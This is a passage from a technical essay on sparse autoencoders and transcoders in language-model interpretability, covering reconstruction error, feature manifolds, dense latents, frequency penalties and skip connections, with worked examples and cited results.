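To see how that can happen, suppose a small SAE misses 30% of the variance and the matrix predicts half of the error. The nonlinear part is 15%. A larger SAE misses only 20%, but the matrix now predicts just a quarter of the error, so the nonlinear part is still 15%. The additional latents have captured only things that the matrix could already predict. (In the other layers they examined, the nonlinear part did shrink a little as the SAEs got wider, though they had fewer SAEs to compare.)

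The sum $\hat{x} + Bx$ matches the activation much better than $\hat{x}$ alone, but nobody has described what $B$ computes. Adding $B$ to an SAE would raise fidelity by copying, much as a transcoder's skip connection can. Engels and colleagues suggest that future SAEs could include a similar dense side channel.

When the trends for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B are extrapolated to SAEs larger than any tested, the total error levels off above the nonlinear error. This splits the total into three parts: error from absent features, which wider SAEs would eventually learn; linear error that would remain at any width; and nonlinear error. The border between the first two depends entirely on the extrapolation.

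Small and large SAEs also fail on the same tokens. Engels and colleagues predicted a larger SAE's squared error on each token by multiplying a smaller SAE's squared error by a single constant. The predictions were good, although they got worse as the difference in size grew. When they split each token's error into linear and nonlinear parts, the linear part shrank as the SAEs got wider, while the nonlinear part stayed mostly the same.

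### Is the nonlinear part a different kind of thing?

Engels and colleagues think the linear and nonlinear parts of the SAE error differ in content, and ran several tests. One test checks how well a weighted sum of a vector's entries predicts its squared length. Suppose one feature adds (3, 0) when it is present, another adds (0, 2), and each is either fully present or absent. The squared length is 9 with only the first present, 4 with only the second, and 13 with both. Adding 3 times the first entry to 2 times the second gives the same numbers, so this weighted sum predicts the squared length perfectly. The same should roughly hold for any sparse sum of nearly perpendicular features. Across 329 SAEs, weighted sums predicted the squared length of the full activation almost perfectly. They predicted the squared length of the nonlinear error notably less well than that of the linear error,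 which suggests that the nonlinear error contains fewer unlearned features.

They also trained two new SAEs, one on the linear error and one on the nonlinear error of an SAE for which the two were about equally large. The SAE trained on nonlinear error missed 59% of the variance, compared with 54% for the other, and its latents scored about five percentage points lower on automated interpretability. These differences are in the expected direction but small, and the SAE still captured 41% of the variance in the supposedly unlearnable nonlinear error.

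Restoring the nonlinear error improves the model's predictions, so the error isn't inert noise. When the researchers added one kind of error at a time back to the SAE's reconstruction, each kind recovered lost performance roughly in proportion to its size. The linear error recovered perhaps slightly more than its proportional share.

In the first of two attempts to shrink the nonlinear error, a slower search algorithm replaced the SAE's encoder, the part that decides which latents are active and how strongly. The dictionary and the number of active latents per token stayed the same. Total FVU fell by 3 to 5%, but the nonlinear error hardly changed, so a poor choice of latents is not its main cause.

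The second attempt was to predict the error at layer 20 from SAE reconstructions of the components that feed into it: the previous residual stream and the outputs of the attention layer and MLP. Each of these explained 4 to 14% of the nonlinear error and 6 to 10% of the total error. That could make the error nodes in a circuit graph somewhat smaller, but most of the error stays unexplained. The SAE's own reconstruction at layer 20 predicted half of the nonlinear error, but this is less impressive than it sounds because the definition of the nonlinear error already includes that reconstruction.

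Their proposed account of all this is

$$x - \hat{x} = \text{Dense}(x) + \text{Introduced}(x) + \sum_{i>m} w_i\,y_i.$$

The sum at the end covers the features $y_i$ that an SAE with $m$ latents hasn't learned. Dense($x$) is any part of the activation that is not a sparse sum of directions. Introduced($x$) is the inaccuracy the SAE adds when it reconstructs the features it has learned. On this account, the linear error is mostly unlearned features and Dense($x$), and the nonlinear error is mostly Introduced($x$).

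To check whether their method can tell these apart, they built artificial activations from an SAE's own latents and added known amounts of noise. Their estimates correlated with the true amounts at 0.98 for the dense component and 0.90 for the introduced one. The method failed when they built the activations from random vectors instead, so it depends on real features being arranged much like SAE latents, which nobody can check directly.

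### Do SAE errors do unusual harm?

A separate line of work examined how the errors affect the model's output. It started with Wes Gurnee's experiment on GPT-2 small, which *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) later revisited. Gurnee replaced residual-stream activations with their SAE reconstructions and, in a second run, with random points equally far from the originals. He used KL divergence to measure how far the next-token probabilities moved from their original values. The reconstructions caused 2.2 to 4.5 times as much divergence as the random points, depending on the layer, and the increase in loss showed a similar gap.

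Gurnee called SAE reconstruction errors pathological because they changed the model's next-token predictions more than random errors of the same size did. This gap remained after he corrected for reconstructions that were too small, and also when he replaced only one token's activation, so errors building up across tokens could not explain it. For SAEs on attention outputs, the ratio between the two effects was much lower, between 0.9 and 1.7. If SAEs make systematic errors in the parts of the activation that affect predictions, reducing the reconstruction error might not make them more faithful.

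Researchers soon questioned the comparison with random points. A random vector in GPT-2 small's 768-dimensional residual stream spreads its length over all directions. If its length is 10, its component along any particular direction is typically about $10/\sqrt{768}$, or 0.36. An SAE error of the same length could lie entirely along a direction that later layers respond to, giving a component of 10. One commenter argued that harmful errors might be a good sign, since an SAE that had found the right directions but got their strengths slightly wrong would make such errors. Jack Lindsey had argued in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), about a different experiment, that undirected noise is a weak baseline because activations probably vary more along some directions than others.

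Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, had tried to fix this by moving from the original activation $x$ toward another activation $x'$. But moving in the direction $x' - x$ also removes part of $x$, and Lee and Heimersheim found that this removal accounts for much of the damage. They proposed using the difference between two unrelated activations, $x_1 - x_2$, which doesn't involve $x$. These are either both taken from real text or both random vectors with the same covariance as real activations.

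The gap mostly disappeared against these baselines. At layer 6, the reconstructions did about as much harm as the covariance-matched vectors. The agreement varied considerably in other layers, and Lee and Heimersheim couldn't say why. Engels and colleagues say the effect disappeared, which slightly overstates the results.

SAE errors do about as much damage as a mixture of features the model really represents, so they don't look uniquely harmful, but they do much more damage than random noise of the same size.

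### Features too rare to learn

The simplest explanation of the residue, which Chris Olah offered in the July 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, is that it consists of features the SAE didn't learn. Anthropic had trained an SAE that found 13 million features in one of its Claude models, including some for neighborhoods of San Francisco. But Claude also has information about the city's small coffee shops and street intersections. If each neighborhood has at least a hundred such places, the model may have at least a hundred times as many features as the SAE found. Most of them would appear so seldom in the training text that no practical SAE could learn them.

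If this explains the residue, the error should keep falling as SAEs grow, and much of it should be linearly predictable. Much of it is linearly predictable, but the nonlinear error in middle layers stays nearly constant as SAEs grow. That doesn't fit the explanation, because learning more features should reduce this error too.

Another prediction is that an SAE trained on a single subject should do better on that subject, because it doesn't have to use latents for anything else. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, tested this by training SAEs for layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B on about 195,000 medical questions and answers, or about 50 million tokens. These SAEs explained 15 to 20% more of the variance than general-purpose Gemma SAEs with the same number of active latents, and recovered more of the model's loss. Many of the new latents were specific, such as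 one for infectious mononucleosis, while latents from the general SAE included one for the word "often" and one for the articles "a" and "an".

The remaining error was also smaller, and a matrix could predict less of it. This is what should happen if the medical SAE had learned features that the general one left in its error. But some of the improvement may have come from the medical SAE learning to reconstruct the uniform format that the researchers used for all the questions. O'Neill and colleagues conclude that a domain-specific SAE of reasonable size can learn all the features its domain requires. Their results don't show this, because a nonlinear error remained that they couldn't explain.

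Unusual inputs provide rougher evidence. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) reports that in small GPT-2-style models and Llama 3.1 8B, inputs unlike the training text activate more latents and often have larger reconstruction errors. This fits with the scrambled prompt on which Ameisen and colleagues found almost nothing but error nodes. It also fits the idea that the unreconstructed part contains rare features, but it would fit most other explanations too.

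### Features that are not single directions

An SAE latent contributes along one fixed direction, but a model may represent some concepts in several dimensions. The days of the week, for instance, could lie on a circle, with midnight on Tuesday falling between Tuesday and Wednesday. Researchers call this shape a feature manifold.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, worked out how manifolds could affect the growth of SAEs. They treat training as a problem of dividing up $N$ latents among the model's features. If feature $i$ is present with frequency $p_i$ and receives $n_i$ latents, the SAE minimizes

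$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i) \quad \text{with} \quad \sum_i n_i = N,$$

where $L_i(n_i)$ is the loss that remains on that feature.

An ordinary feature, which is either present or absent, needs only one latent. The loss is therefore lowest when each of the $N$ most common features has its own latent. If feature frequencies fall off as $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, the loss falls as $N^{-\alpha}$, so rare features alone are enough to produce a power law.

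A circle can take up many more latents. The researchers trained SAEs on points on a circle and found that the loss kept falling as dozens of latents divided the circle into ever shorter arcs. They describe such cases by $L_i(n) = n^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of features with at least one latent still grows in proportion to $N$. If $\beta$ is smaller, it grows only as

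$$D(N) \propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)},$$

because further latents on common manifolds reduce the loss more than latents for new features do. In one simulation, a single common manifold took most of the latents, and an SAE with 100 million of them found only 3 million features.

An SAE like this would keep improving on FVU while explaining hardly anything new, and the rare features would stay in the error. It is a milder version of the lookup table, with many latents storing points on a shape that a person could describe in a sentence.

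Whether real SAEs behave this way depends on $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which are both unknown. Michaud and colleagues estimate that $\alpha$ could be 0.5 to 0.7, based on how often latents in the Gemma SAEs are active. They measured a $\beta$ of about 0.05 for hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, an SAE with ten times as many latents would learn only five times as many features.

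But all points on a hollow sphere are equally far from the center, whereas real features probably vary in intensity. When the researchers allowed for this, the SAEs stopped benefiting from more latents after about two per dimension, one for the positive direction and one for the negative. They regard this as the strongest argument that manifolds are not a serious problem. They also checked whether latents crowd together, as the bad case predicts, because latents that cover one small manifold should point in almost the same direction. In the Gemma SAEs they examined, very few latents had such close neighbors, and in one SAE they inspected further, those neighbors were dead latents, which never activate. The image model Inception-v1 did show crowding, but the latents there may just be duplicates.

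This evidence concerns simple shapes. Olah suggests that a manifold may ripple through many other dimensions so that the model can tell neighboring points apart. If so, someone who kept only the main dimensions would dismiss the ripples as noise, even though the model relies on them. Michaud and colleagues say they don't know how an SAE would handle ripples.

### Noise from superposition

Because features in superposition overlap, computing with one of them slightly disturbs others. Theoretical models suggest that networks need some form of error correction to stop these disturbances from building up. Part of the residue could be disturbances that later layers have not yet removed. This part would have little structure, much like the Gaussian noise in Gao and colleagues' experiment, and removing it should do no harm.

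Heimersheim and Mendel found behavior in GPT-2 small that resembles error correction. When they rotated a real activation in a random direction, the output barely changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees. Artificial activations showed no plateau. A commenter objected that this doesn't require superposition, since a model that works properly on familiar activations might show the same plateau. Heimersheim later added a note expressing less confidence in a second result, about which directions are most sensitive, because its baseline was flawed.

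The loss experiment by Engels and colleagues counts against noise as the main explanation, at least for the SAEs they tested. Restoring the nonlinear error helped the model in proportion to the error's size, which shouldn't happen if the model filters that error out.

### Errors that the SAE makes itself

The same experiment can't rule out that the SAE creates much of the nonlinear error. Suppose the model's activation is (10, 4) and the SAE has the right two latents but reconstructs (9, 5). The error (1, -1) contains no concept that the SAE missed. Adding it back improves the model's predictions only by undoing the SAE's mistake.

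On this reading, the nonlinear error should depend on how researchers train the SAE. The evidence is mixed. A better choice of latents hardly reduced the error, so any mistakes probably lie in the dictionary's directions or in the sparsity requirement. SAEs of different sizes reconstruct the same tokens poorly, but they were all trained with one method and could share its faults. O'Neill and colleagues cite Paulo and Belrose's finding that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting values learn substantially different features. At least some of those dictionaries must then describe the activations using features that the model doesn't use.

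Changing the training objective changes the error. End-to-end SAEs learn to preserve the model's output and not just the activation, so they tend to have large reconstruction errors that have little effect on the output. Lee and Heimersheim moved activations increasing distances along these error directions. The output barely changed up to a distance of about 50, and then the divergence rose steeply. For comparison, two real activations at that layer are about 82 apart on average. In a forum post about the same experiments, they suggest that these SAEs reach a low divergence by using parts of the space where real activations seldom lie. Such an SAE would score well on loss recovered, but its reconstructions would be vectors that the original model rarely produces.

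## Do latents that are active most of the time explain anything?

The part of an activation that an SAE does reconstruct can also be hard to interpret. Nearly every SAE has some dense latents, usually defined as those active on more than 10% of tokens, and many of them have no obvious meaning.

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind explained why training allows them. Many SAEs pay a fixed penalty $\lambda$ for each active latent. If latent $i$ is active on a share $\omega_i$ of tokens, the average penalty per token is

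$$\lambda \sum_i \omega_i = \lambda \cdot \text{L0}.$$

The sparsity penalty depends only on the total activity across latents, so one latent that is active on every token adds as much to it as 100 latents that are each active on 1% of tokens. TopK SAEs also don't limit how often the same latent can be among the $k$ active ones.

If activations vary widely along some direction on every token, an SAE with no latent for that direction makes a large error on every token. A dense latent removes that error and adds at most one to L0.

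Suppose a dictionary has 16,384 latents and an L0 of 50, and ten of the latents are active on 90% of tokens. Those ten account for 9 of the 50 latents active on an average token. The other 16,374 account for the remaining 41, so each is active on about 0.25% of tokens on average, and the dictionary still looks very sparse. But the ten dense latents record ten numbers about nearly every activation. (A latent can only add a positive amount of its direction, but a constant offset lets it represent negative values too. If a coordinate ranges from -3 to 7, the offset can be -3 and the latent can add between 0 and 10.) Together, the ten latents copy a ten-dimensional part of the activation, which explains nothing unless somebody can say what the ten numbers mean.

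*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) found that, across several families of SAEs, typically 0.02 to 0.04% of an SAE's latents were active on more than 90% of inputs. That would be three to seven latents in a dictionary of 16,384. In most designs, the densest latent was typically active on at least 99% of inputs, but for TopK SAEs the figure was only about 60%. In the most extreme case, a JumpReLU SAE for a Pythia model, 10.18% of the latents were active on more than 90% of inputs. That SAE is therefore not very sparse, since over 9% of its dictionary is active on an average input.

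A high L0 can have a similar effect. An SAE allowed $k$ latents per token could learn the $k$ directions along which activations vary most and use them on every token. Gao and colleagues looked for this in GPT-2 small, whose activations have 768 dimensions. Many dense latents began to appear at around $k=256$, and they were common at $k=512$. By that point, widening the dictionary reduced the error much less, and the latents seemed noticeably harder to interpret.

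### Interpretability scores

The average automated interpretability score weights every latent equally, so ten opaque latents among 16,384 barely affect it. Smith and colleagues give an extreme example in which a dictionary has $M$ latents for activations with $N$ dimensions, where $M$ is much larger than $N$. All but $N$ of the latents stand for particular pairs of neighboring tokens, and the other $N$ reconstruct the entire activation. The average score is excellent because nearly every latent has a clear description, but the $N$ that reconstruct the activation have none.

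They recommend weighting each latent's score by how often it is active. In the dictionary with ten dense latents, suppose those ten score 0.2 and all the others score 0.8. The plain average is 0.80, and the weighted average is (9 × 0.2 + 41 × 0.8)/50, or 0.69. The weighted average may still be too high, because a dense latent can account for much more of the activation than its share of L0.

Some scores even favor dense latents. Gao and colleagues tested a method that describes each latent by short text patterns and checks whether the patterns predict when it is active. The SAE with the densest latents did well because "any text" is a good prediction for a latent that is active almost everywhere. The test doesn't measure how strongly the latent is active, which is where most of a dense latent's information must be.

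### Pairs of opposite latents

Gao and colleagues trained SAEs on GPT-2 small in different ways and repeatedly found the same dense latents. The densest was active on about 40% of tokens and grew stronger toward the end of the text. The next densest was active on about 35% and was stronger toward the beginning. Another responded to the first token, and another to repetitive text such as lists of dates. These last two were also weakly active on many tokens where the researchers saw no pattern.

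Dense latents often came in pairs that pointed in almost exactly opposite directions. Gao and colleagues suspected a training failure, in which one latent cancels activity that the other should not have had.

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, have a simpler explanation: an SAE uses two latents to represent one line. Since latents can't be negative, one of them covers the positive values along the line and the other the negative values. To measure how closely a latent $i$ matches this pattern, they compute

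$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\ \cos(e_i, e_j)\cdot\cos(d_i, d_j),$$

where $e$ is the direction a latent responds to and $d$ is the direction it adds. If both are exactly opposite for some pair, each cosine is -1 and the score is 1. (Two identical latents would also score 1, but the researchers found none.) Most latents that were active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The pattern held for GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, and for both TopK and JumpReLU SAEs.

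An earlier workshop paper, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, reports that the two latents in such a pair are never active on the same token. Latents that are never active together can't cancel each other's activity, which favors the simpler explanation, at least for the SAEs in that study. Each pair therefore also adds at most one to L0.

### Removing the dense directions

Sun and colleagues then asked whether dense latents come from the training procedure or from the activations. They trained an SAE on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, found the subspace that its dense latents span, and set that part of every activation to zero. An SAE trained on the altered activations had almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents, the new SAE still had dense latents. The results were similar for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768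 latents. Longer training didn't reduce the number of dense latents.

The experiment shows that dense latents arise from something in the activations and aren't accidents of a particular training run. It doesn't show that the model uses the directions or that they represent concepts. Training rewards an SAE for learning a dense latent for any direction that varies a lot on every token, and removing the direction removes that reward, whatever the direction is for. A comparison with a subspace containing the same amount of variation would have been more informative than a comparison with the same number of latents.

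### Six kinds of dense latent

Sun and colleagues studied what dense latents represent in public SAEs for every layer of Gemma 2 2B, each with about 16,000 latents. They used automated tests to sort the dense latents into six classes, and they describe the tests' cutoffs as reasonable choices for illustration.

| Class | Test |
|---|---|
| Position | A correlation stronger than 0.4, positive or negative, with the distance from the start of the text, the last line break or the last period |
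| Context binding | When steering along the latent changes the topic of the model's text, the change goes the expected way more than 75% of the time |
| Nullspace | More than 20% of the direction it responds to lies in ten dimensions that have very little direct effect on the next token |
| Alphabet | At least 90 of the 100 tokens it promotes or suppresses most start with the same character |
| Meaningful words | Whether a token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb predicts the latent's activity with a score above 0.75, where chance is 0.5 |
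| Principal component | A cosine similarity above 0.75 with the direction along which activations vary most |

Position latents are the easiest to understand. A model needs a rough measure of how far into a sentence each token is, if only to predict the period, so this signal should be present on every token. Latents for position in a sentence or paragraph occur mainly before layer 10. The paragraph latents did not respond when the researchers inserted extra line breaks, so they seem to track real paragraphs and not just formatting.

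Alphabet latents affect the model's prediction of the next token. One latent at layer 25, active on 16% of tokens, affects the prediction of tokens that begin with R. The researchers found 114 alphabet latents at this layer. Of these, 21 were dense, making up 20% of the layer's dense latents.

Nullspace latents made up another 40%. They are hard to interpret from the text they are active on, and the tokens they promote are mostly meaningless. But some of them affect how confident the model is. The combined activity of one opposite pair closely followed the entropy of the model's prediction, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over possible next tokens. Removing the pair's direction lowered the entropy. Freezing the normalization denominator made this effect much smaller, so the model seems to use the direction to scale its other signals up or down. Attribution graphs freeze the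 same denominators and would miss much of what such a latent does. Other nullspace latents had almost no effect on entropy, and their function is unknown.

Context-binding latents stay active over long stretches of text, but on different subjects in different documents. In one document, one latent of a pair was active on facts about a casino and the other on the search for a buyer. In another, the same two latents were active on healthcare and on a press conference. Sun and colleagues suggest that these latents' directions work like registers, which hold whichever topic is current.

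The researchers tested this by steering the model. They gave it a text of at least 400 tokens, removed both latents of a pair, and then added one back at twice its earlier strength while the model continued the text. A second language model judged which latent's examples the continuation resembled. When the examples came from the same document, the judge was undecided in only 2 to 5% of cases for the most successful pairs. It was undecided in 53 to 80% of cases when the examples came from other documents. They acknowledge that a direction with one general but obscure meaning could produce similar results.

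Sun and colleagues have explained less than half of the dense latents they found.

### Real but still opaque

The paper's title calls dense latents features. The experiments support this in that many dense latents correspond to stable directions in the activations, and the model uses some of these directions. This does not show that anyone understands the latents, and whether anyone does depends on the class of latent.

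Principal-component latents are clearly real but opaque. A pair of them consistently reconstructs most of the direction of greatest variance in the activations, and the pair persists when researchers change the SAE's width or L0. But these latents generally have no recognizable meaning and fit none of the other classes. The direction of greatest variance is a statistical property of the activations, so identifying it doesn't explain what the model represents there.

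Assigning a latent to one of the other classes can also leave much of its activity unexplained. A latent that just passes the position test, with a correlation of 0.4, may depend mostly on other things, because position accounts for only 16% of its variation. No single description works for the context-binding latents. When a language model described one of them using examples from one document, it wrote about trauma and children's mental health, and using examples from another, it wrote about the band Greta Van Fleet. Given examples from several documents, it produced phrases that would fit almost any text.

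Treating dense latents individually is also a problem because sparsity, which normally helps determine which directions an SAE learns, does little to separate dense features. If two features rarely occur together, separate latents for them leave only one active at a time, while latents for mixtures of the two would both have to be active. Two dense features are present together most of the time, so both latents are usually active whether or not they mix the features. For example, the values (10, 4) along two dense directions become about (9.9, 4.2) along axes rotated by 45 degrees, with the same reconstruction and the same L0.

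Sun and colleagues therefore caution that dense latents may span the right subspace without lining up with the features in it. The workshop paper supports this, since SAEs trained from different random starting values learned the same dense subspace but different latents within it. A label for one of these latents may describe a mixture that another training run would divide differently. Some dense latents might also be noisy combinations of many sparse features rather than dense features.

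Dense latents still have advantages over error nodes. In an attribution graph, a dense latent has incoming edges, so researchers can trace what activates it. They can also change the strength of the same latent on every prompt and see what happens, which is how Sun and colleagues found the effect on entropy.

### Penalizing frequency

Some researchers have tried to train SAEs without dense latents. One option might be the older L1 penalty, which penalizes latents for how strongly they activate. In a comment on *JumpReLU SAEs Early Access to Gemma 2 SAEs*, one of the developers guessed that this would solve the problem, but they hadn't checked, and the penalty worsened the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. The guess may be wrong, since *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* found that ReLU SAEs, which researchers usually train with an L1 penalty, also tended to have at least one latent that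 was almost always active.

Smith and colleagues instead changed the penalty on JumpReLU SAEs so that it grows faster for frequent latents:

$$\lambda \sum_i \omega_i\left(1 + \frac{\omega_i}{\omega_0}\right).$$

The constant $\omega_0$ sets the frequency at which the extra penalty becomes important. With $\omega_0 = 0.1$, the total penalty is only 1% larger than before for a latent active on 0.1% of tokens, but ten times as large for one active on 90%. They had considered penalizing just the square of the frequency, but this penalizes rare latents too little, and the SAE ends up with few latents that are either very frequent or very rare.

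They trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, with $\omega_0$ set to 0.1 or 0.01. The penalty removed nearly all the high-frequency latents and hardly changed the distribution of the others. Reconstruction was slightly worse than for standard JumpReLU SAEs with the same L0, but compared well with TopK and Gated SAEs, two other common designs.

The effect on interpretability was less clear. Unweighted average scores showed no consistent pattern. When the researchers weighted the scores by frequency, the new SAEs tended to beat standard JumpReLU SAEs, although Gated SAEs seemed best at low L0. The new SAEs also became more interpretable as L0 rose past a certain point, while other kinds became less so. The researchers had no good explanation for this.

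They were also unsure whether the method was an improvement, partly because the penalty might just split an opaque dense latent into several opaque latents that are each active less often. Such a split does lower the penalty. With $\omega_0 = 0.1$, a latent that is active on 90% of tokens contributes 0.9 × (1 + 9) = 9 to the sum. Nine latents that divide the same tokens evenly contribute 9 × 0.1 × (1 + 1) = 1.8. They can add exactly the same vectors, and L0 doesn't change.

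The small loss in reconstruction makes this worry more serious. A frequency penalty changes the dictionary but not the activations, so the signal that the dense latents carried must end up either in the error or in other latents. If the dense latents accounted for much of the activation and the error barely grew, other latents must now carry most of that signal.

Splitting a latent could make each piece easier to describe. For example, a latent for position in a text might become ten, one for each successive hundred tokens. But together the ten suggest separate concepts where the model may have one continuous quantity, as when an SAE divides a circle into short arcs.

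A reader of the DeepMind post similarly objected that if dense latents are the axes of a dense subspace, breaking them up could improve interpretability scores while moving the dictionary further from the model's own features. One of the researchers agreed that this was quite plausible. Another replied that an ad hoc training method is fine as long as the evaluation measures what people care about. The reader doubted that automated interpretability scores do this reliably. That doubt seems justified, given how such scores treat dense latents.

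Sun and colleagues also oppose removing dense latents with penalties. They would prefer SAEs with a separate part for dense subspaces, similar to the dense side channel that Engels and colleagues suggested for the predictable part of the error.

Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind released in December 2025, nevertheless uses a strong frequency penalty. Its main sparsity penalty keeps the number of active latents near a target $L^\star$ by charging

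$$\lambda\,\frac{2}{L^\star}\big(\text{L0} - L^\star\big)^2,$$

where L0 here is the number active on the token in question. A second penalty applies specifically to high-frequency latents. McDougall and colleagues report that this combination eliminated every latent with a frequency above 10% from the residual-stream SAEs they examined. Among the remaining latents, the more frequent ones were still slightly less interpretable.

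The absence of dense latents in these SAEs is weak evidence that the model lacks dense features, because the frequency penalty would have removed those latents even if the model had such features. The release also includes transcoders with a linear skip connection, which McDougall and colleagues added partly so that a transcoder wouldn't have to use latents for the linear part of an MLP. A dense signal that passes through the skip connection adds nothing to L0 and incurs no frequency penalty.

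## How much can a skip connection carry?

A skip transcoder is an ordinary transcoder with one extra matrix, which multiplies the input and adds the result straight to the output:

$$f(x) = W_2\,\text{TopK}(W_1x + b_1) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_2.$$

The first term is the usual sum of latents, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ are constants. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose introduced the design in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* because a small number of latents can't respond to changes in the input the way an MLP does.

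Take an input on which $k$ latents are active. If a small change to the input leaves the same latents active, the transcoder's Jacobian is

$$J = W_{\text{skip}} + \sum_{i\ \text{active}} d_i\,e_i^{\top},$$

where latent $i$ responds to the direction $e_i$ and adds the direction $d_i$. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions its output can take. Each term in the sum has rank 1, so without $W_{\text{skip}}$ the rank of $J$ is at most $k$. An MLP in GPT-2 small has 768 inputs, 768 outputs and 3,072 neurons, so its Jacobian can have rank 768. A transcoder with 32 active latents doesn't react at all to small changes along at least 736 of the 768 independent input directions.

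Suppose a layer doubles its input, so that (5, 2) becomes (10, 4). A single latent can produce this output if its activity is 0.2 times the first coordinate and it adds the vector (10, 4) scaled by that activity. But if the input changes to (5, 3), the layer outputs (10, 6) and the latent still gives (10, 4). Another latent that responded to this change would miss a different one. A skip matrix that doubles its input matches the layer on every input without any latents.

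"It doubles the input" also explains that layer well. A trained skip matrix for GPT-2 small, however, has 589,824 entries and doesn't come with a one-sentence explanation.

### No cost to interpretability

Paulo and colleagues found that transcoder latents score higher on automated interpretability than SAE latents, although transcoders sometimes reconstruct less accurately. Adding a skip connection fixed the reconstruction problem without lowering the interpretability scores. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) cites these results as its reason for focusing on skip transcoders. *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (2025), which tests written explanations by substituting them for latents, also uses a skip transcoder and leaves a deeper analysis of the skip connection for future work.

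The scores show that adding a skip connection doesn't make the latents harder to describe. This is useful to know, because the latents could have become fragments that make sense only alongside the skip matrix. But the matrix itself isn't scored, so the average would be the same even if the matrix did nearly all of the computation. Weighting the scores by frequency helps with dense latents but still leaves the matrix unscored.

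To see how much L0 hides by leaving out the skip matrix, write the matrix as a sum over its singular vectors:

$$W_{\text{skip}} = \sum_{j=1}^{768}\sigma_j\,u_j v_j^{\top}.$$

Each term measures the input along one direction $v_j$ and adds a proportional amount of another direction $u_j$. A pair of opposite dense latents, like those in SAEs, can do exactly the same job, since

$$\text{ReLU}(v_j\cdot x)\,u_j - \text{ReLU}(-v_j\cdot x)\,u_j = (v_j\cdot x)\,u_j.$$

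A transcoder that used a pair of latents for each of the 768 terms would have one latent of each pair active at a time. Its L0 would be about 800 instead of 32, and it would be considered dense. A skip matrix does the same computation and leaves L0 at 32. In *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2025), a GPT-2 transcoder with 24,576 latents has 37.7 million parameters, and the skip matrix adds less than 2% to that.

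### Eight points out of 98

Suppose a linear map alone captures 90% of the variance in an MLP's output, and a skip transcoder for that MLP has an FVU of 2%. The transcoder explains 98% of the variance, but its latents account for only 8 percentage points of that. The interpretability scores cover only the latents.

A transcoder without the skip connection might have explained 94 points, because its latents would have approximated much of the linear map themselves. Adding the skip connection then cuts the FVU from 6% to 2%, while the share that latents account for could fall from 94 points to as few as 8. (The exact division is partly a matter of convention. Training adjusts the matrix and the latents together, and some of the output could come from either.)

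A more informative score would grade the latents only on the variance that the linear map leaves unexplained. Here that is 10 points. The latents capture 8 of them and miss 2, so their FVU on the nonlinear part is 20%. Computing this only requires fitting a linear map first.

The 90% figure is invented, but there is evidence that many MLPs have nearly linear effects. In *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, Balogh (2026) replaced single MLPs in six small models with linear maps fitted to them, then measured the rise in perplexity. Perplexity is higher when a model predicts text less well.

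| Model | Cheapest layer to replace | Most expensive layer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | +1.6% | +12.3% |
| GPT-2 Large | +0.38% | +3.7% |
| Pythia-160M | +8.6% | +117.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | +1.9% | +513.2% |

In most of the GPT-2 layers, a skip matrix with no latents would therefore do well on a measure like loss recovered, but in the first layer of Pythia-2.8B it would ruin the model's predictions. So the same kind of skip transcoder could rely mostly on its matrix in one layer and mostly on its latents in another, and a single figure for the whole model would hide this.

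However, a linear approximation of an MLP layer may barely raise perplexity even if the layer isn't linear. An MLP adds its output to the residual stream, and if that output is small compared with what is already there, even a bad approximation has little effect on perplexity. Balogh offers this as one possible explanation.

The average also hides large differences between tokens. At layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, the linear map raised the loss by 0.003 on the median token but by 0.45 at the 95th percentile. The tokens that need the nonlinear part vary with context. Balogh took the tokens whose loss rose most on one set of Wikipedia articles and checked them on other articles. The correlation between the two sets of losses was only 0.041. The 8 points that the latents explain may therefore include most of what matters on a small share of tokens.

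### The case for a linear path

That unevenness is part of the argument for skip connections. A skip connection lets a transcoder's latents specialize in the nonlinear part of the computation, when they would otherwise have to divide a simple linear operation into many arbitrary pieces. McDougall and colleagues add that some features spread over several layers, and that a layer may just rotate such a feature and pass it on. They think a learned linear map describes this more faithfully than a set of new latents.

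Unlike an error node, the skip matrix is the same on every prompt, it responds when the input changes, and a researcher can trace a signal backwards through it. It is also simpler than the MLP, which in GPT-2 small has about eight times as many weights. Because the skip matrix is linear, its response to two changes in the input is the sum of its responses to each, whereas the MLP's response to one change depends on everything else in the input.

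Mathematical tools for analyzing linear maps can produce real insights. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (2025) derives formulas for the best linear and quadratic approximations to an MLP with one hidden layer. For networks that recognize handwritten digits, the quadratic approximations explained well over 95% of the variance. The paper also uses features of the linear and quadratic approximations to design altered images that fool the original network, which is good evidence that the approximations capture something the network does. But digit recognition is far easier than language, and these approximations already had very high fidelity.

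For a language model, the obvious approach is to examine the singular vectors with the largest $\sigma_j$ and work out what each $v_j$ detects and what each $u_j$ does. This may be hard because of superposition, which means that the model's features overlap and outnumber the singular vectors. In GPT-2 small, the matrix has at most 768 pairs of singular vectors, and the $v_j$ are perpendicular to one another, as are the $u_j$. Most singular vectors would therefore be mixtures of many features. The skip connection can be analyzed in principle, but it will remain opaque until someone describes a useful share of these vectors.

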